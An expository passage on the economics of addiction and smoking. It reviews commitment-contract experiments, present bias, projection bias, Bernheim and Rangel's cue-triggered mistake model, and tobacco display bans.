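Carrera, Royer and colleagues, in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, ran an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 participants. They offered contracts that penalised people for going too seldom, and also contracts for going less. Many people signed up to go more, and about half of them also signed up to go less, as one would expect if they had chosen each contract by tossing a coin. Someone who signs both is probably confused, or agreeing to whatever the researchers offer. Not all the demand was noise, though, because people who signed up to go more did go more often as a result.

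Carrera and colleagues also measured present bias separately, and found little connection between people's actual or perceived bias and whether they signed. When they gave people information that made them more aware of their bias, fewer signed. This would be surprising if awareness were the main source of demand, but it doesn't rule out present bias. In the drinking example, suppose the woman thinks her β is 0.8. She expects a net gain from drinking of 0.4 on an ordinary evening, so she agrees to a fine of 0.5, thinking it will stop her. Her true β is 0.7, which makes the gain 1.6, so she drinks and pays the fine. If she learns her true β, she refuses a fine of that size because she knows it won't stop her.

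In *When Commitment Fails*, John warns that offering commitment, which makes fully sophisticated people better off, may harm those who only partly understand their bias. The many smokers who lost their deposits in the Philippines may have been harmed in this way. Carrera and colleagues estimated that their contracts left consumers worse off overall, and that a subsidy per gym visit would have achieved the same average increase in attendance more efficiently.

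Some of these objections apply less to Schilbach's evidence than to the gym contracts. Fewer than 7 per cent of the men gave inconsistent answers in any session, and the share choosing sobriety pay fell as its cost rose. But he did not offer anyone a contract for arriving drunk, so he couldn't check in the same way whether some men would agree to anything. The men also came to his office every day to take a test for alcohol, and may have wanted to appear serious about drinking less. Schilbach grants that he can't rule this out, but replies that the stakes were high, that the men chose repeatedly, and that demand is low in most other studies where participants have the same reason to please. The last point would be stronger if those studies had involved the same daily contact. He also notes that the men were choosing between payments from the study, so they may not have felt they were giving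 up their own money.

Even a naive person can choose an organisation that restricts her. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, argues that people may join organisations simply because their members have done well in the past. For example, an alcoholic can pick a strict clinic because it worked for a friend, even if he doesn't foresee his own self-control problems.

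### Present bias or fear of cues

If even some of the Chennai drivers wanted the commitment they chose, Becker and Murphy's model is wrong about those men. The learning model of Orphanides and Zervos doesn't explain their choice either, because a person who is unsure how a drug will affect her should want to keep her options open. Present bias could explain it, but John points out that models of temptation also predict demand for commitment. In those models, resisting a drink takes effort even when a person succeeds, so she might pay to have the bottle out of the house even if she would have kept to her plan not to open it.

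Bernheim and Rangel's model gives another reason to want commitment. Someone in the cold mode, who weighs all the consequences, may fear that a cue will put her in the hot mode, and may pay to prevent it. The Philippine data fit this explanation as well as they fit present bias. Of the smokers who opened an account, 66 per cent said they tried to avoid places that made them want to smoke, compared with 51 per cent of those who declined, though the difference was no longer clear once Giné and colleagues accounted for other characteristics.

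The kind of commitment smokers choose could in principle help distinguish present bias from cue-triggered mistakes. A fine deters only someone who takes it into account when tempted. A smoker who feared only the hot mode, in which cues trigger smoking regardless of the consequences, would expect to smoke anyway and lose her deposit. She would therefore want an obstacle, such as a medicine that blocks the effect of nicotine. A smoker with present bias could use either a deposit or an obstacle. Deposit contracts are therefore some evidence that the hot mode is not the whole explanation, at least for the people who sign them.

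But a craving can be strong without being irresistible. One of the women who opened an account worked in a smoky bar where customers offered her cigarettes. She told an interviewer that fear of losing her savings had helped her resist. She passed her test and stayed off cigarettes for a year, then started again and was soon smoking about 20 a day. Present bias could explain why she needed the deposit, and so could strong cravings that she could resist only when the penalty was large enough. Separating the two explanations would require offering the same contract to smokers who face different cues, which neither the Philippine bank nor Halpern and colleagues did.

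## Misjudging future craving, and why attempts to quit fail

Fifty-four of the 83 Philippine smokers who staked money on quitting lost it. Naive present bias could explain their losses, but so could projection bias, because a smoker who underestimates her future cravings will also be too confident of quitting. The standard model of projection bias comes from Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003).

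### Predicting future tastes from present ones

In the model, people know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far. Let u(c, s) be a person's satisfaction from consumption c when she is in state s. The state can be a stock of past use or something briefer, such as hunger or craving. If she is now in state s′, she predicts that

predicted u(c, s) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′)

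where α lies between 0 and 1 (and has nothing to do with the coefficients α_cS and α_SS). When α is 0 she predicts her tastes correctly, and when α is 1 she expects them to stay as they are now.

An experiment on snacks by Read and van Leeuwen, which Loewenstein and colleagues cite, fits this pattern. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, at a time of day when they would be either hungry or full. Among those who would be hungry, 78 per cent chose an unhealthy snack if they were hungry when choosing, and 56 per cent if they had just eaten. Among those who would be full, the figures were 42 and 26 per cent. The workers who had just eaten knew that hunger would make an unhealthy snack more attractive, since they chose one more often for a time when they would be hungry than for a time when they would be full (56 against 26 per cent), but they allowed for only part of the effect.

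A person with projection bias chooses the plan that looks best given her predictions of her future tastes. Those predictions shift with her current state, so she may drop the plan without having learned anything new, even if she weighs the present and the future consistently. Loewenstein and colleagues assume that she doesn't know this about herself. They argue that nobody can be aware of a misprediction while making it, but that a person may know she is prone to such errors, like shoppers who avoid buying food on an empty stomach. The simple model therefore can't explain why some Chennai drinkers paid to be sober, but a version in which people know they are prone to these errors could.

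### Starting to smoke

In the earlier example, the light smoker's evening is worth 10 without a cigarette and 12 with one, and the heavy smoker's is worth 2 without and 7 with. If the light smoker's α is 0.5 and she imagines being a heavy smoker, she predicts that her evenings will be worth 6 without cigarettes and 9.5 with them. She expects a heavy habit to lower the value of an evening with cigarettes by 2.5, when it will lower it by 5. She also expects a cigarette to add 3.5 to her evening by then, when it will add 5, so she underestimates how much she will want one.

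Loewenstein and colleagues consider the second mistake the more damaging because it lets people start with a sincere plan to stop. In their example, a stressed student takes up smoking and plans to quit when she graduates, but by then she is addicted.

Repeated chances to buy make the problem worse, as Loewenstein and colleagues show for durable goods. Suppose a tent costs 120, lasts 100 days and is worth 1 a day on average. Someone who predicts her tastes correctly never buys it. If her α is 0.5, she buys it on the first day that she feels it is worth 1.5 a day, because she then values it at 125. She may have refused many times before, but one purchase is enough, and it is hard to undo. Starting to smoke is similar to the extent that addiction is hard to reverse.

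Projection bias also connects the two types of smoker in the studies of future prices. A smoker with α at 0 is Becker and Murphy's planner, and one with α at 1 is the myopic smoker. A smoker in between looks ahead but underestimates how much smoking now will change her later tastes. In the simple case where the stock wears off within a year, she counts only 1 − α of the effect that this year's smoking has on next year's satisfaction. If the data record the smoking she plans, the ratio of the coefficient on future smoking to the coefficient on past smoking is then δ(1 − α) instead of δ. With δ at 0.95, the ratio of 0.32 from the American state data would imply an α of about 0.66. Heavy discounting or poorly foreseen prices would also lower the ratio, and the data record actual smoking, so this is a poor estimate of α. But the calculation does show that evidence of foresight is compatible with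 a large projection bias.

### Planning to quit just after a cigarette

Projection bias can make a smoker start quitting and then give up. Suppose an evening with cigarettes is worth 7 to her whatever her state. An evening without them is worth 8 if she feels as she does just after smoking, −2 if she is in withdrawal, and 10 once she is free of the habit. Withdrawal lasts 10 evenings, and she looks 50 evenings ahead. Over those 50 evenings, quitting is worth 380 and continuing to smoke is worth 350, so she should quit.

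Just after a cigarette, with α at 0.5, she considers quitting. She expects a withdrawal evening to be worth 3 and a free evening to be worth 9, which makes quitting worth 390, so she decides to quit. The next evening she is in withdrawal and projects that feeling onto the future. She judges withdrawal accurately but values a free evening at only 4, less than an evening with cigarettes. She smokes, abandoning a worthwhile plan because she underestimates how much better she would feel after withdrawal.

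In other cases, trying to quit is itself a mistake. If she looks only 35 evenings ahead, smoking is worth 245 and quitting 230, but just after a cigarette, when her craving is low, she thinks quitting is worth 255. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that misjudging future craving is why some addicts make repeated, painful attempts to quit when their craving is low and fail when it returns, while others never try because their craving is high when they think about quitting.

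### Measuring predictions of craving

The most direct test asks addicts to value a drug they will receive later, sometimes when they are craving it and sometimes when they are not. Jarrett's *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (2007) summarises such a test by Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues, with 13 heroin addicts who were taking buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Over eight weeks, the participants made real choices between cash and an extra dose, either just before or just after taking their current dose. They would receive what they chose five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. The median value of the extra dose was $60 for people who were craving and $35 for people who had just taken a dose.

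Present bias can't explain this difference, because the cash and the extra dose would arrive on the same day and a present-biased person would discount both equally. If money values are a fair measure of satisfaction, the difference also implies a large α. Even if an extra dose were worth nothing to someone who had just had one, α would have to be 25/60, or about 0.42, to bring $60 down to $35. If it were worth $20, α would be 0.63.

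However, the study had only 13 participants, all in treatment. Projection bias also doesn't explain why participants who were craving valued an extra dose at $75 if they got it immediately but at only $60 if they got it in five days, when they would be craving too.

In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (2008), the psychologist Michael Sayette and colleagues assigned 98 cigarette smokers to three groups. One group gave up cigarettes for 12 hours before a first session, then held a lit cigarette without smoking it, to bring on a craving. A second group smoked right up to the session and held a roll of tape instead, according to Cancer Research UK's *Nicotine cravings hit harder than people imagine* (2008). Both groups named the smallest payment for which they would delay smoking by five minutes at a second session, when everyone would be craving. The third group came only to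 the second session.

At the second session, the smokers could change their price. Nearly half of those who had not been craving when they first named a price now asked for more, compared with a quarter of those who had been craving, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting?* (2008). The average price rose significantly only in the group that had not been craving. If the groups were about equal in size, that difference is roughly eight people, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

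These participants smoked at least 10 cigarettes a day and had presumably felt many cravings, yet they underestimated the next one, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. But they had no interest in quitting, and the experiment measured a five-minute delay, which is much easier than giving up. Loewenstein, who also worked on this study, suggested that people who have never smoked must be even worse at imagining the craving. That is plausible, but the experiment included only smokers, so it didn't test this.

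### What young smokers expect

Predictions of smoking over several years are also too optimistic. Loewenstein and colleagues cite figures for American high school seniors. Among those who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15 per cent predicted that they might be smoking in five years, but 42 per cent were, and 28 per cent smoked daily. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 68 per cent predicted that they would still be smoking, and 80 per cent were smoking at least half a pack.

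Projection bias predicts the larger error among light smokers, because their present tastes are furthest from an addict's. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that heavy smokers, who already knew the craving, should not have been so far off. The heavy smokers may have answered just after a cigarette, or they may have overestimated their self-control. If they did overestimate it, the same overconfidence could explain part of the light smokers' error.

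Answers of this kind can also make people look worse at forecasting than they are. A student who thinks she has a 40 per cent chance of still smoking can honestly say she expects to have stopped. But if everyone who expected to stop had at least an even chance, half or more of them should have succeeded. Among the heavy-smoking seniors whom Gruber and Köszegi describe, only 26 per cent of those who expected to stop did so, so they were too optimistic. The American survey figures for adults record whether people want to quit and whether they have tried, not whether they expect to succeed.

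### Four explanations of a failed attempt

A failed attempt to quit has at least four possible explanations. With projection bias, the smoker underestimated how bad withdrawal would feel. With naive present bias, she knew how it would feel but wrongly expected to put up with it. She may be slowly learning, through each attempt, how hard quitting is for her. Or she may know that quitting is usually hard, but try in case it turns out to be easy this time.

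Bernheim and Rangel argue that, among earlier theories, only naive present bias and projection bias can explain a smoker who intended to quit whatever happened and then relapsed. A smoker who treats quitting as a gamble never had that intention, because she always planned to abandon the attempt if it proved too hard.

The table gives an observation that would separate each pair of explanations.

| Explanations | Observation that would separate them |
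|---|---|
| Projection bias and naive present bias | Ask a smoker for a forecast of her smoking after a cigarette and again during a craving. Projection bias makes the second forecast higher. Naive present bias alone makes both equally low. |
| Projection bias and slow learning | Ask people who have tried to quit many times. Learning makes their forecasts accurate. With projection bias, forecasts still depend on how they feel when asked. |
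| Projection bias and a gamble | Compare the chance of success that smokers state just after a cigarette with their actual success rate. A gambler's estimate is right on average. Projection bias makes it too high. |
| Naive present bias and slow learning | Tell smokers how hard people like them find withdrawal. A learner becomes less confident. A naive smoker already knew, and stays confident. |
| Naive present bias and a gamble | Check whether smokers begin on the day they chose. A gambler usually does. A naive smoker tends to put it off. |
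| Slow learning and a gamble | Follow the same smokers through several attempts. A learner changes her forecast after each failure. A gambler, who expects fresh luck each time, does not. |

The last comparison requires more than showing that people on their fifth attempt succeed less often than people on their first. Those who find quitting easy succeed early, so the people still trying are mostly those who find it hard, whether or not anyone has learned anything.

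Trying to quit can be a reasonable gamble even when failure is likely. Suppose an attempt causes a smoker 20 units of discomfort whether or not it succeeds, and quitting brings her 200 units of benefit. She should try whenever her chance of success is above 10 per cent, and about 21 per cent of Americans who tried in 2024 quit for at least six months. Even a smoker with only an 8.8 per cent chance of quitting each year has about a two-in-three chance of having quit after 12 years, if she doesn't relapse later. So the high failure rate doesn't by itself show that smokers make mistakes, though the heavy-smoking seniors' forecasts are hard to explain as a gamble.

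Projection bias can also make people overestimate their future smoking, which present bias does not. A smoker who forecasts her smoking during a craving should smoke less than she predicted if her cravings are usually weaker than that one, whereas a naive present-biased smoker will smoke more than she planned. *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals* (2022) cites earlier research in which smokers who were craving cigarettes overestimated how much they would want them later, as projection bias predicts.

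The 2022 study supports the naive explanation. It linked smokers' poorer insight into their own judgements to a weaker awareness of their preference reversals, in which a person prefers a larger, later reward in advance but takes a smaller, earlier one when it is available. But the rewards were money, and the smokers were free to smoke beforehand, so the experiment may not show how they would choose during a craving. A smoker can also have both biases. *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation* (Chaloupka, Levy and White, 2019) used a field experiment to estimate biases among smokers.

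## Cue-triggered mistakes: using against one's own preference

The smokers described so far may plan or forecast badly, but each lights a cigarette because smoking seems best to her at that moment. Bernheim and Rangel's *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), the published version of the working paper that lists the eight patterns of addiction, drops that assumption. It has three premises: addicts often use by mistake, past use makes them sensitive to the cues that trigger these mistakes, and they know this about themselves and try to manage it. The last premise distinguishes these addicts from naive smokers and smokers with projection bias, who don't foresee their errors.

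### From history to lapse

In the model, a state s represents a person's history of drug use, from 0 for someone who has never used the drug to N for the most addicted. Using the drug in one period moves her up a state and abstaining moves her down one, but nobody who has used it returns to 0. The state is a coarser version of the stock of past consumption.

She starts each period in the cold mode and decides how to live. Exposure, such as going to a party where people have the drug, is the most enjoyable choice and brings the most cues. Avoidance, such as staying at home or going to an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting, is duller but brings fewer. Rehabilitation is duller still and costs money, but it makes the drug unavailable. She then meets cues at random, and with probability π they put her in the hot mode, in which she always uses the drug if she can get it. Otherwise she stays cold and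 does what she planned. The probability π is higher with exposure than with avoidance, never falls as her history grows, and is 0 for someone who has never used the drug.

Her tastes are the same in both modes. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that the cue focuses her attention on the drug and its high, or keeps her from thinking about the consequences, so she doesn't choose what she would prefer if she considered everything.

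She has four plans to choose from. She can go out and use the drug, go out meaning to abstain, stay in meaning to abstain, or enter rehabilitation. (Staying in to use the drug is never best, because it gives up an enjoyable evening to avoid cues that no longer matter.) Bernheim and Rangel write the value of entering a period in state s as

V(s) = the largest, over the four plans, of u + ωb + δ[(1 − ω)V(s − 1) + ωV(s + 1)]

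where u is her satisfaction without the drug, b is the immediate gain from using it, and ω is the probability that she ends up using it. If she plans to use, ω is 1. If she means to abstain, ω is π, and in rehabilitation it is 0. Someone who abstains in state 1 stays there, and so does someone who uses in state N. Because V appears on both sides, her value today already includes every lapse she can expect later. If π were 0 in every state, she would be an ordinary planner.

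Her best plan depends on the loss in future value from using once, D = δ[V(s − 1) − V(s + 1)]. Suppose an evening out is worth 10 to her, an evening in is worth 8, and an evening in a clinic is worth 4 after subtracting its cost. Using the drug adds 5. She lapses with probability 0.30 if she goes out and 0.05 if she stays in.

| Plan | Value of the evening, counting future cost | Best when D is |
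|---|---|---|
| Go out and use | 15 − D | below 5 |
| Go out, meaning to abstain | 11.5 − 0.3D | 5 to 13 |
| Stay in, meaning to abstain | 8.25 − 0.05D | 13 to 85 |
| Enter rehabilitation | 4 | above 85 |

If D is 10, she goes out although she knows she will use the drug on 3 evenings in 10 against her own wishes. The risk is worth taking because she enjoys the evening out, but each lapse leaves her worse off than if she had abstained.

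### Relapse, avoidance and resignation

With a drug whose harm builds up faster with heavier use, a person moves down the table. She uses it freely at first, then tries to abstain without changing her habits, then stays away from cues, and finally checks into a clinic. When she comes out, her state is lower and she relaxes her precautions, which makes another lapse more likely. For the most addicted, D can shrink again, because someone who has already lost her job and her friends has less to lose from another dose. She then goes back to using on purpose, which Bernheim and Rangel call resignation.

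Lapses also come in runs. Suppose there are three states after first use, the harm is great enough that she always means to abstain, and her chance of a lapse is 0.1 in the lowest state, 0.3 in the middle one and 0.6 in the highest. In the long run she uses the drug in about 17 per cent of periods. Her chance of using is about 46 per cent in the period after a lapse, compared with 10 per cent in the lowest state.

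Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, simulated people who live for 2,000 weeks and can be in any of 50 states of addiction. With a drug resembling heroin, for which the chance of a cue-triggered lapse rises to 80 per cent a week, most people stay in low states through abstinence and rehabilitation, and an unlucky few become heavily addicted. All the simulated people have the same tastes, so in this model bad luck with cues is enough to make one person an addict and not another. With a drug resembling cigarettes, people smoke on purpose until roughly the 25th state and then, as their health worsens, alternate between smoking and trying to abstain.

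The simulations also weaken one of Bernheim and Rangel's arguments. Bernheim and Rangel criticized earlier theories for assuming that past use raises the extra satisfaction from a further dose. Their general model doesn't need that assumption, since a growing π is enough to produce addiction, but in both simulations they assumed that this satisfaction triples with use.

Heavy use is not always a mistake in the model. Someone who would choose the drug in the cold mode loses nothing by being in the hot mode. Some heroin users enter a clinic with no intention of staying clean, because a break restores the high that tolerance has dulled, and they might not manage the break at home.

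The model gives "that was a mistake" a clear meaning, since the person who lapsed would have been better off abstaining even by the tastes she had at the time. To explain why she says so while using, Bernheim and Rangel also assume that she returns to the cold mode as soon as she has taken the drug, while the high is still beginning. This doesn't fit their own example of the heroin user who knew, as he rushed out to buy, that he was heading for disaster. A lapse of attention can't explain what he did if he was thinking about the disaster. An impulse strong enough to override what he knew could explain it, and the 2005 article moves towards that explanation.

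Complete recovery is also hard to explain with this model. Because π is above 0 for everyone who has ever used the drug, every former user eventually relapses, which agrees with the Alcoholics Anonymous teaching that nobody stops being an alcoholic. But about two-thirds of Americans who ever smoked have quit. With a weekly lapse risk of 0.05, a former smoker would have only a 7 per cent chance of getting through a year without a cigarette. For 9 in 10 to get through ten years, the risk would have to be about 0.0002. The model allows a risk that small in the lowest state but doesn't explain why it would fall so far. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* adds a mechanism for this, in which the payoff from use declines as a person gets older and her control over cravings improves.

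### Wanting without liking

Bernheim and Rangel justify the hot mode with research on the mesolimbic dopamine system, a pathway from near the base of the brain to regions involved in motivation and planning. Neuroscientists once thought that addictive drugs work by making this system produce pleasure. By 1997, Roy Wise, one of the researchers who proposed that theory, no longer believed that pleasure is proportional to dopamine.

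Experiments by Wolfram Schultz and others suggested a different role for dopamine. The animals, often monkeys, saw a cue and received a reward a few seconds later. At first their dopamine cells fired when the reward arrived. After some training the cells fired at the cue instead, in proportion to the size of the reward. If the experimenters then increased the reward, the cells fired at both the cue and the reward until the animals had learned the new amount. The dopamine system therefore seems to forecast rewards and correct its forecasts when they are wrong.

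Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argued that the brain handles "wanting" a thing separately from "liking" it. They and other researchers used rats' facial expressions to judge how much the animals liked a taste. Rats with massive damage to the dopamine system still showed normal liking. Injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine from this system, made rats want a reward more but not like it more. In people, drugs that block dopamine did not reduce the pleasure that users reported from amphetamine or nicotine.

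Bernheim and Rangel use these findings to explain craving. With ordinary goods, the forecast stops growing once it matches the pleasure, because the cells stop responding to a correctly predicted reward. An addictive drug releases dopamine directly, however much pleasure it gives, so the forecast triggered by the cue keeps growing and comes to far exceed that pleasure. The person feels this as a craving. She can resist it by thinking about the consequences, but knowing that the forecast is wrong doesn't correct it.

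The research they cite dates from 2005 or earlier, and they acknowledged gaps in it. They could not satisfactorily explain why wanting and liking diverge, and only conjectured that evolution had not prepared the brain for such potent substances. Hallucinogens, which some researchers class as addictive, don't seem to stimulate the dopamine system strongly. The evidence on liking also comes mainly from rats' reactions to tastes, which are quite different from a smoker's judgement of her life.

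The step from brain research to mistakes depends on treating "liking" as what the person prefers. But an addict usually wants to quit for the sake of her health, money or family, not for the kind of pleasure that researchers infer from a rat's facial expressions. Evidence that she wants the drug out of proportion to her enjoyment therefore doesn't establish that using it goes against her preferences as a whole. She might use it to relieve an unpleasant craving. Bernheim and Rangel accept that cravings may feel bad, but leave this out of their basic model to study mistakes in isolation.

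### When the cue changes what she wants

David Laibson's 2001 cue theory builds on the unpleasantness of craving and treats the resulting use as a sound choice. According to *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior* (Pennesi, 2020), the theory gives each cue its own compensatory process, which builds up through past use in the presence of that cue and is active only when the cue appears. In effect, the smoker has a separate stock of past consumption for each cue. A smoker who always has a cigarette with her coffee wants one when she has coffee and not otherwise. Pennesi objects that the theory doesn't explain how the process begins the first time a person meets a cue.

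Suppose an evening without a cue is worth 10 to a smoker if she abstains and 9 if she smokes, counting the future harm. In Laibson's theory, a cue changes these values, say to 2 and 7, so smoking becomes the better choice and she smokes. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, the values stay at 10 and 9, but the cue makes her smoke anyway, and she loses 1.

| Once she has met the cue | Cue changes tastes (Laibson) | Cue triggers a mistake (Bernheim and Rangel) |
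|---|---|---|
| She can buy cigarettes | smokes, evening worth 7 | smokes, evening worth 9 |
| The shop is shut | can't smoke, evening worth 2 | can't smoke, evening worth 10 |
| Most she would pay beforehand to avoid the cue, if she could buy | 3 | 1 |
| Most she would pay beforehand to avoid the cue, if the shop were shut | 8 | 0 |

In both columns she pays to avoid cues, so cue avoidance alone doesn't distinguish the theories. They differ on whether she wants cigarettes within reach when a cue comes. Bernheim and Rangel apply this reasoning to residential clinics. If cravings only changed tastes, addicts would prefer a clinic that kept the drug in stock for patients who asked for it, but they don't. It is also hard to explain why someone would take disulfiram if her later wish to drink will be sound. But a person with a present bias would make both choices too, so these facts are evidence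 against Laibson's cue theory but don't establish the hot mode.

### Leaving the cues behind

The standard evidence that surroundings matter is the low relapse rate of the Vietnam veterans, which Lee Robins and her colleagues documented in the 1970s. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, moving to a place with fewer reminders lowers π in every state. Use falls by a larger proportion than π does, because fewer lapses keep the user in the lower states, where she is less likely to lapse again. If the move cuts the three lapse risks in the earlier example to a fifth, to 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12, the share of periods in which she uses falls to about an eighth, from 17 to 2 per cent.

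Laibson's theory predicts the same fall in drug use, because cues left behind in Saigon no longer make the drug more attractive. The veterans' recovery is evidence that cues matter, though not experimental evidence, and it doesn't show whether taking a drug in response to a cue is a mistake.

Experiments on cues come closer to showing cause and effect, but most of those used to support the model involve temptations other than addictive goods. The psychologist Walter Mischel offered children one sweet immediately or two if they waited for the experimenter to return. Children waited much longer when the sweet was covered. Suggesting that they think about something else also helped, but telling them not to think about the sweet backfired, because they kept checking whether they were thinking about it. Children under four had no preference about whether the sweet was covered, but those over five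 asked for it to be hidden. Covering a sweet gives a child no new information about it, so the effect must come from attention or from a craving triggered by seeing it. The older children's request resembles an addict's choice to stay at home to avoid cues.

Experiments with drugs are less clear on this point. Rats that had learned to give themselves cocaine returned to the drug when experimenters stimulated their brains' memory centres, but the stimulation was direct and not through a place or a smell. In the experiment by Sayette's team, the craving smokers held a lit cigarette but had also gone 12 hours without smoking, so the effect of the cue can't be separated from that of withdrawal.

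If the hot mode could begin before a person takes her daily pill for addiction, she would skip it on exactly the days when she needed it, and a longer-lasting drug would work better. Longer-acting drugs do lead to fewer relapses, which hints at cue-triggered mistakes. But people also forget pills, and a present-biased patient would put off taking them, so both could contribute to the result.

### What a lapse costs her

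If someone's drug use is partly a mistake, an economist can't tell from her drug purchases how much it harms her. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, her choices in the cold mode still follow her preferences, so the economist can use those instead. A person who means to abstain will pay to lower her chance of a lapse, and the amount shows how much she wants to avoid one.

In the example, she lapses with probability 0.30 if she goes out and 0.05 if she stays in. A lapse gives her b now and costs her D later, so its net harm is D − b. Staying in lowers her expected harm by (0.30 − 0.05) × (D − b). If she pays $2 for this, counting both what she spends and the fun she misses, then

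0.25 × (D − b) ≥ 2

and the harm of a lapse is at least $8. This matches the table, where she starts to stay in when D reaches 13, which is 8 more than the gain of 5. If she would refuse to pay $3, the harm is no more than $12.

The calculation depends on what she believes. If she thinks staying in lowers her risk only to 0.20, her paying $2 implies a harm of at least $20. Other benefits of staying in lower the minimum. If it also saves her a dollar on drinks, she is paying only $1 to prevent lapses, and the minimum is $4.

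What her $2 payment shows also depends on the mechanism. If she has a β of 0.7 and counts the high as part of the present, her payment implies that 0.25 × (0.7D − 5) ≥ 2. D is then at least 18.6, so a lapse costs her at least $13.60 by the standard she would apply in advance. In Laibson's theory, the $2 would measure how unpleasant the cue is rather than the harm of smoking. Asking what she would pay to avoid the cue when no drug is for sale would help separate these readings, because the strict hot-mode model predicts that she would pay nothing.

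### Price and the hot mode

The model assumes that a person in the hot mode always uses the drug, whatever it costs. This seems to conflict with the evidence that addicts respond to prices. Bernheim and Rangel call the assumption extreme and think it more realistic that people respond to price in the hot mode, but less than in the cold one. How much they respond affects the case for taxing addictive goods, because a tax can't prevent mistakes that people would make at any price.

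Even the extreme version is consistent with lower sales after a price rise. The person with D at 10 goes out and hopes to abstain. If the price rises by $4, her gain from using falls from 5 to 1 and the harm of a lapse rises from 5 to 9, so staying in becomes the better plan. Her use falls from 30 to 5 per cent of evenings, even though she would pay any price once a cue had triggered her to use. When Schilbach paid the Chennai drinkers to come to the office sober, they did so more often, perhaps likewise by avoiding the places where they drank. The case of the Philippine woman who worked in a smoky bar is harder to explain, because her deposit helped her resist cues she couldn't avoid, but it is a single account.

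The simulations don't support a simple link between the hot mode and weak price responses either. In the 2005 article, a 1 per cent price rise cuts use of the heroin-like drug by 0.97 per cent and barely changes use of the cigarette-like one, although cue-triggered lapses are much more common with heroin. Bernheim and Rangel admit that the cigarette result is probably unrealistic, and estimates from actual smokers show a much larger response.

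Their account of the brain also suggests that loss of control is a matter of degree. A stronger craving makes it harder to think about consequences, but even severe addicts sometimes resist. If "hot mode" means only the occasions when resistance fails, the person always uses in hot mode by definition. It is still unclear whether a higher price makes resistance succeed more often, and so whether π depends on price.

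In Pennesi's model, a cold self and a hot self each value the options, and a stronger cue gives the hot self more weight in the decision. Suppose a smoker's cold self values buying a pack at −$4 and her hot self values it at +$6, both net of the price. If the hot self has weight φ, buying the pack is worth −4(1 − φ) + 6φ = −4 + 10φ dollars, so she buys it when φ is above 0.4. If the price rises by $1, both values fall by $1, and she buys only when φ is above 0.5. Cues that put φ between 0.4 and 0.5 no longer make her buy, but stronger ones still do. Bernheim and Rangel's model resembles the special case in which φ jumps from 0 to 1 when the cue passes a threshold.

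A surprise price increase could distinguish the two models. If a shop raised its price after recovering smokers had already encountered the cue, they could no longer respond by staying at home. The strict model predicts that as many of them would buy as before, whereas Pennesi's predicts that some would walk away.

A person can also react strongly to cues for more than one reason, as Pennesi shows with advertising. Pollay and colleagues estimated in 1996 that teenagers were about three times as responsive to cigarette advertisements as adults. Teenagers may give the hot self more weight when they see an advertisement, or their hot selves may like the product more. Fewer advertisements would help in both cases, but making the product less appealing would help mainly in the second.

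## Removing cues by law: display bans and plain packaging

Governments have come close to testing the cue models by requiring shops to hide cigarettes and manufacturers to sell them in unbranded packs. The cigarettes stay the same and smokers can still buy them, so if nothing else changed at the same time, a fall in smoking would suggest that the sight of cigarettes makes some people smoke.

### What each model predicts

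In Becker and Murphy's model, a smoker's choice depends on her past consumption, the price and what she expects in the future. A shutter over the cigarette display changes none of these, so she asks for her usual pack. A smoker with present bias does the same, because the shutter doesn't change when the pleasure and the harm arrive. Either might buy slightly less if she dislikes having to ask. Projection bias matters only if the display makes her crave a cigarette. She may then assume that the craving will last and buy a carton instead of a pack.

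The table shows the predicted effect of hiding cigarettes when price and information stay fixed.

| Model | Smokers who meant to buy | People trying to quit | People who have never smoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | none | none | none |
| Present bias | none | none | none |
| Projection bias | smaller purchases, if displays cause craving | fewer purchases, if displays cause craving | none |
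| Cue changes tastes (Laibson) | somewhat fewer purchases | fewer unplanned purchases | none |
| Cue triggers a mistake (Bernheim and Rangel) | none | fewer unplanned purchases | none |

Even a strong effect on people trying to quit would be hard to see in total sales. Suppose 100 smokers visit a shop. Ninety come to buy cigarettes and 10 are trying to quit. If 3 of the 10 give in when they see the display, and only 1 does when it is hidden, hiding it cuts purchases from 93 to 91. Unplanned purchases fall by two-thirds, but total sales fall by only about 2 per cent.

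A display ban could lead some careful people to lapse more often. In the earlier example of Bernheim and Rangel's model, a person lapses with probability 0.30 if she goes out and 0.05 if she stays in. Suppose a ban reduces the probability when she goes out to 0.10. Someone who loses 10 in future value from a lapse was already going out, and she now lapses a third as often. Someone who loses 20 used to stay in, but going out is now safe enough to be worth the risk, so her chance of a lapse rises from 0.05 to 0.10. She is better off, since her evening is worth 8.5 instead of 7.25, but a survey would record more smoking.

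The column for people who have never smoked matters because the laws are largely meant to protect children. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a person who has never used a drug can't enter the hot mode. If hiding cigarettes stops teenagers from starting, it is probably because displays work as advertising or make smoking look normal, and neither effect is a cue-triggered mistake.

### Display bans and young people

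Iceland introduced the first display ban in 2001, followed by Ireland, Thailand, Norway, Scotland, Russia and other countries, according to *Evaluating the Effects of Denmark's New Tobacco Control Act*, the plan for a Danish study. England's ban covered large shops from 6 April 2012 and all others from 6 April 2015. Scotland's ban began a year after England's for large shops and also covered small ones from April 2015. The British government had argued that displays encourage children to start smoking and undermine attempts to quit.

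Most of the research on young people asks whether they notice displays, know the brands or feel open to smoking. For *Impact of a ban on the open display of tobacco products* (2019), Ford, MacKintosh and colleagues surveyed British 11- to 16-year-olds before the ban, midway through it and after it, and analysed the 2,953 who had never smoked. The Department of Health and Social Care's *A Post Implementation Review Report of Tobacco Legislation* (2021) cites evidence that young people became less susceptible to smoking as they grew less aware of brands. Removing advertising could plausibly have this effect, but the finding doesn't show whether it prevents relapse, because these children had no smoking habit.

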